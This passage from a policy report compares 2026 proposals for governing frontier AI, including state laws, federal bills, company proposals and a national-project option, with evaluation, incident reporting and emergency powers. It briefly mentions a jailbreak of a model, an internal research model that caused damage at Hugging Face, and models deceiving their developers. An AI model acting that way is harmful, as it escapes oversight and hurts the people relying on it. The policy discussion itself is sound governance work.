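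| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A safety framework, a report with each new model, serious incidents within 72 hours, and audit results | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
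| EU AI Act, enforceable against these developers since August 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and of smaller ones the Commission designates | Risk assessments and test results for the Commission, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Act's code of practice | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict or recall a model, but developers need no approval beforehand |

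For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, while a first violation in New York or Illinois would cost at most $1 million. The state laws therefore depend more on publicity and on employees reporting problems than on fines. By November, New York had opened registration for the developers its law covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits as annual checks of compliance, which only the state's attorney general can enforce. The audits and the duty to have a framework both start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have already set a national standard in practice, because developers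 sell the same models everywhere.

Illinois developers must also send the state's emergency agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). California has a similar rule. These summaries could alert officials to a powerful model before anyone sells it, though officials would be relying on the developer's own account of the risks.

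California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. The governor vetoed it, and none of the later state bills that CSIS examined includes such a requirement. Drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement from both. CSIS concludes that the bills that pass are modest and mirror what companies already do. Such laws change little at a careful company, but they make it harder for that company to become less careful later.

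### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. On December 3, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed on the first deadlines with the companies. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the end of December each company must have an internal team monitoring its models' safety and have hired an outside auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that company board reviews and standards for controlling models are due in January. Unlike the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, the accord has deadlines, but a company that misses one faces no penalty.

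Congress has spent much of the year arguing about state regulation of AI. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but left in place laws that apply to all businesses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for audits, incident reports and a uniform national standard. An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment.

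Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

Then in early December members of Congress put forward three stronger texts. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, set out the differences:

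- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, with private organisations doing the testing.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on private testers, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined it.

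Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Transformer judged after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Even a bill that passed quickly could take effect late. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would wait 18 months. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. By comparison, Anthropic announced four Mythos models in less than eight months of 2026.

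### Leave the decision with the companies

Loesel (2026) makes the case against federal approval of new AI models in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. A developer earns nothing from a new model until it can sell it, so whoever controls approval can demand concessions. Loesel argues that officials might begin by asking for guardrails against cyberweapons, and that a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

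In China, registration became a licence. The government began making internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it extended the system to public chatbots and added security assessments. Regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's political output as well as its safety. Loesel would keep CAISI's testing voluntary and hold it a few weeks before release, which needs no new law.

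Political pressure is a real danger, but the Fable 5 order in June, a month after Loesel wrote, weakens the case for having no regulator. It gave officials the leverage he feared without any licensing statute or published standard. The regulators in his Chinese example also don't have to defend their decisions before independent courts, so the example is an argument for strict legal limits on an American regulator as well as for not having one.

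The case for company control also assumes that companies have enough reason to be careful. Other industries offer some evidence on this. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2025) covers seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, patient records and payment cards. The bodies that set up these regimes had generally concluded that market forces would not produce adequate protection.

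Electricity regulation is the closest match to AI policy before 2026. For years, an industry group now called NERC set voluntary reliability standards. Some utilities didn't fully follow them, even though one weak utility can cause blackouts for its neighbours. After a huge blackout in 2003, Congress gave NERC the power to penalise companies. The industry's expertise was useful throughout, and its members still write the standards, but the federal government now approves and enforces them.

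This comparison is limited because RAND studied protection against theft, sabotage and similar failures, which is easier to specify than whether a model is safe to release. Mitch and colleagues also had too little public data to say which regime produced the best security.

### Test every model, but give no one a veto

OpenAI told policymakers in 2023 that powerful models should need licences, according to CSIS, but it now proposes something weaker. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and give it money, secure computers and the power to hire quickly at competitive pay. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would assess what each model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision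 but would have to publish the findings and its response.

OpenAI argues that the government has classified knowledge no company can match, but that a new agency needs time to build its skills before taking on more responsibility. OpenAI also wants to protect gradual releases, in which a developer learns from each version, and to avoid making one institution the gatekeeper.

Publication alone would have helped in June, because the public could have read CAISI's own account of Fable 5's safeguards instead of Anthropic's description of that account. If a company ignored a published warning, anyone who later sued it could also use that as powerful evidence, provided that the law held developers liable. OpenAI says the law should do so, but it states this as a single principle and gives no detail.

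The deadline weakens the requirement, because the developer may release the model without penalty if CAISI doesn't finish in time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement therefore works only if CAISI has enough staff to finish on time. If five developers each finished a covered model every two months, CAISI would have 30 reviews to do a year, but it was completing about 24 a year up to May 2026. At that rate, at least six models a year would be released unexamined, and more if the new reviews were more thorough.

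Agencies do fall behind their workloads. Mitch and colleagues report that the office enforcing the health-privacy law HIPAA lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. At one point it had 60 investigators for the whole country. Special hiring powers would help, but Congress would have to keep funding the staff.

Khan's other main worry is that Congress could override state laws before a federal system is working. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that in one sentence, but there is no agreed way yet to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If the state laws were overridden first, developers might answer to no working system for years. OpenAI would benefit from that gap, whether or not it wants one. Anthropic opposes overriding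 state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal.

### Give the government power to say no

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department took his company's models offline. The essay compares frontier models to airliners, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. It proposes that qualified outsiders test each large model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

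Until then Amodei had mostly supported transparency laws. He says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. Mythos Preview convinced him that the risks had arrived.

A power to block is different from a licence. Under the MONITOR Act a developer would have to wait until the regulator said yes. Under the fuller proposal from Anthropic (2026), a release could go ahead unless an agency found one of four failures:

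1. The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards on.

The agency could seek fines, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also lists safeguards against abuse of these powers. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, or might be barred from acting on its own judgement of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that last rule because it lost its Pentagon business over a political dispute, but every other developer would benefit too.

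*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a more precise limit on emergency powers. ARI is the group behind the September letter asking Trump to publish his review framework. Its proposal would let a few named senior officials immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and the order lasted 18 days. Under ARI's rule, it would have expired at the same time on Monday unless Commerce had asked a court for an extension.

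Opponents say that requiring approval would slow American companies while Chinese ones continued. The effect depends on whether the delay is fixed or grows. If every American release moves back by 30 days, the four- to seven-month lead in hacking that UK AISI measured shrinks by one month and then stays the same. But if a backlog adds another 30 days with each new model, a five-month lead disappears after five releases.

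Government approval programmes can develop backlogs. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, could not keep up with applications, and Mitch and colleagues found that some agencies used services FedRAMP had not approved. Businesses waiting for an American model could similarly turn to a Chinese one. A firm deadline would prevent that, but someone has to decide what happens when officials miss it. OpenAI would allow the developer to release the model. If the parties disputed whether a safeguard was good enough, ARI would stop deployment until they settled it.

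The other common objection is that big companies write rules that only big companies can afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic would exempt any developer with less than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, unless it spent over $1 billion a year on research, and ARI would exempt those spending under $100 million a year on training. Most start-ups would therefore pay nothing, but Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 4 percent of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.1 percent from one with $20 billion. The government could reduce this gap by paying for the tests, but it could hardly exempt the smaller company, whose model might be just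 as dangerous.

### Let private auditors do the checking

Government has trouble hiring people who understand frontier models, while private evaluators can pay more and expand faster. Illinois, the White House accord, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act all rely on private evaluators.

An auditor may want to please the company that hires it. Banks and shops that handle card payments must have their systems scanned under rules the card industry wrote for itself. According to Mitch and colleagues, independent researchers found that some of the scanners missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security holes received certificates. Anthropic expects developers to go "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators.

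ARI would introduce private auditors in three phases. In the first, the government would examine every developer itself. In the second, it would work alongside an accredited firm chosen by the developer for each type of risk. In the third, two firms would do most of the examining, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. The government would still do some examinations itself to check the firms' work.

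Under ARI's plan, only the government could decide whether a developer's safety framework was good enough. This addresses a weakness in compliance audits such as Illinois's: an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own framework has to pass a company that follows a bad one.

ARI and Anthropic acknowledge that a mature market of such auditors doesn't exist, but the White House gave six companies less than four weeks to hire one. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be quicker to set up and more independent. That seems right for the next few years, if Congress funds the testing. Private auditors become more useful as the number of developers grows.

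The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise on Trump's June order, under which the NSA judges models without an outside check. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models first. These centres have secure buildings and take no money from developers. Because they depend on the Defense Department, they would be better at checking developers' claims than the Pentagon's.

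### Bring development under closer state control

The SAFE AI Act would go beyond testing finished models by letting CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow or how much it puts into developing them, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. ARI would have developers report every quarter on how much of their research AI does, and have a standing team examine each company, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. It would not limit the pace of development.

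The most centralized option is a single national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how such a project might work but does not recommend one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at every kind of mental work.) The president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to direct scarce chips to the project. Competing developers would then have too little compute to train frontier models, even though the government had not bought their companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act gives the president that much power.

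Supporters of a national project see AI as a strategic weapon. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. RAND has found that companies alone may be unable to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights, and a national project could draw on the government's security services for help. It would also end the race between American developers, though it could intensify the race with China.

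But the same government would then build the models, judge their safety and use them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or refuse each major training run. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. These safeguards are sensible but would depend heavily on the board's independence from the president. There would be no rival American developer to expose a bad judgement, and secrecy would keep out most other critics. Given how little the White House has published about its present reviews, this lack of scrutiny is a strong reason to prefer outside regulation while it might still work.

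### How each approach would have handled the events of 2026

| Approach | Mythos access list | Fable 5 jailbreak report | Model still inside the company | Open-weight release | Gulf data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies decide | Company chooses | Company decides, unless officials find another law to use | Little outside control | Company decides | Export rules only |
| Testing without a veto | Probably not covered | Published test before launch, no recall | Periodic outside assessment | Tested, but can go ahead | Export rules only |
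| Power to block or license | Could stop access but not widen it | Could suspend the model | Covered by SAFE and ARI | Works only before release | Could require security for weights |
| Private auditors | No say over who gets in | Annual audit too late | Covered if the auditor has access | Annual audit too late | Could inspect security |
| National project | Government chooses | Government decides | Government controls it | Government decides for American models | Government decides |

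Most of the proposals are meant to stop dangerous models, so they do little for a hospital or water company that wanted Mythos and could not get it. The compulsory test OpenAI proposes would come before a public release, which Mythos Preview never had. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal comes closest to solving this problem. It would have the standards agency NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. An excluded utility could then show that it qualified, but the criteria would not create more computing time.

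The Fable 5 case shows the danger of restricting a regulator too tightly. Under Anthropic's strictest option, officials could not have acted on Amazon's report until an evaluator had found a significant risk. That would protect a developer from a competitor's exaggerated complaint, but it would also leave a truly dangerous jailbreak available while the evaluator worked. ARI's emergency order handles this better because officials can act at once but soon have to persuade a judge.

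OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals both cover accidents inside the company poorly. OpenAI would require reports of serious incidents involving "deployed models", which might leave out the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Anthropic's definition covers stolen weights, catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases where a model deceives its developer, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. The companies wrote these definitions in June, before either had disclosed its intrusions, and Congress has no reason to copy them now. Evaluators stationed at the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, might have seen OpenAI's warnings in May and June.

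Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, so a licence makes sense for them even if a power to block is enough for closed models. Revenue thresholds also work badly for open models, since a developer that gives its model away may never earn $500 million. ARI's training-cost test would catch more of these developers. No American licence would stop a Chinese company from posting weights online. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using unevaluated models, which would protect the agencies but not banks or hospitals.

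Rules about releasing models mostly do not apply to the Gulf data centres. Anthropic's proposal would require developers to protect the machines that run their models as well as those that train them, and this duty could extend to weights held in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's equivalent rule covers only unreleased weights, so it might not apply to the models Microsoft already sells from there. Neither rule would determine whether the data centre should be in Abu Dhabi. Unless Congress also changed export law, G42 would keep its July exemption from chip licences on the same terms.
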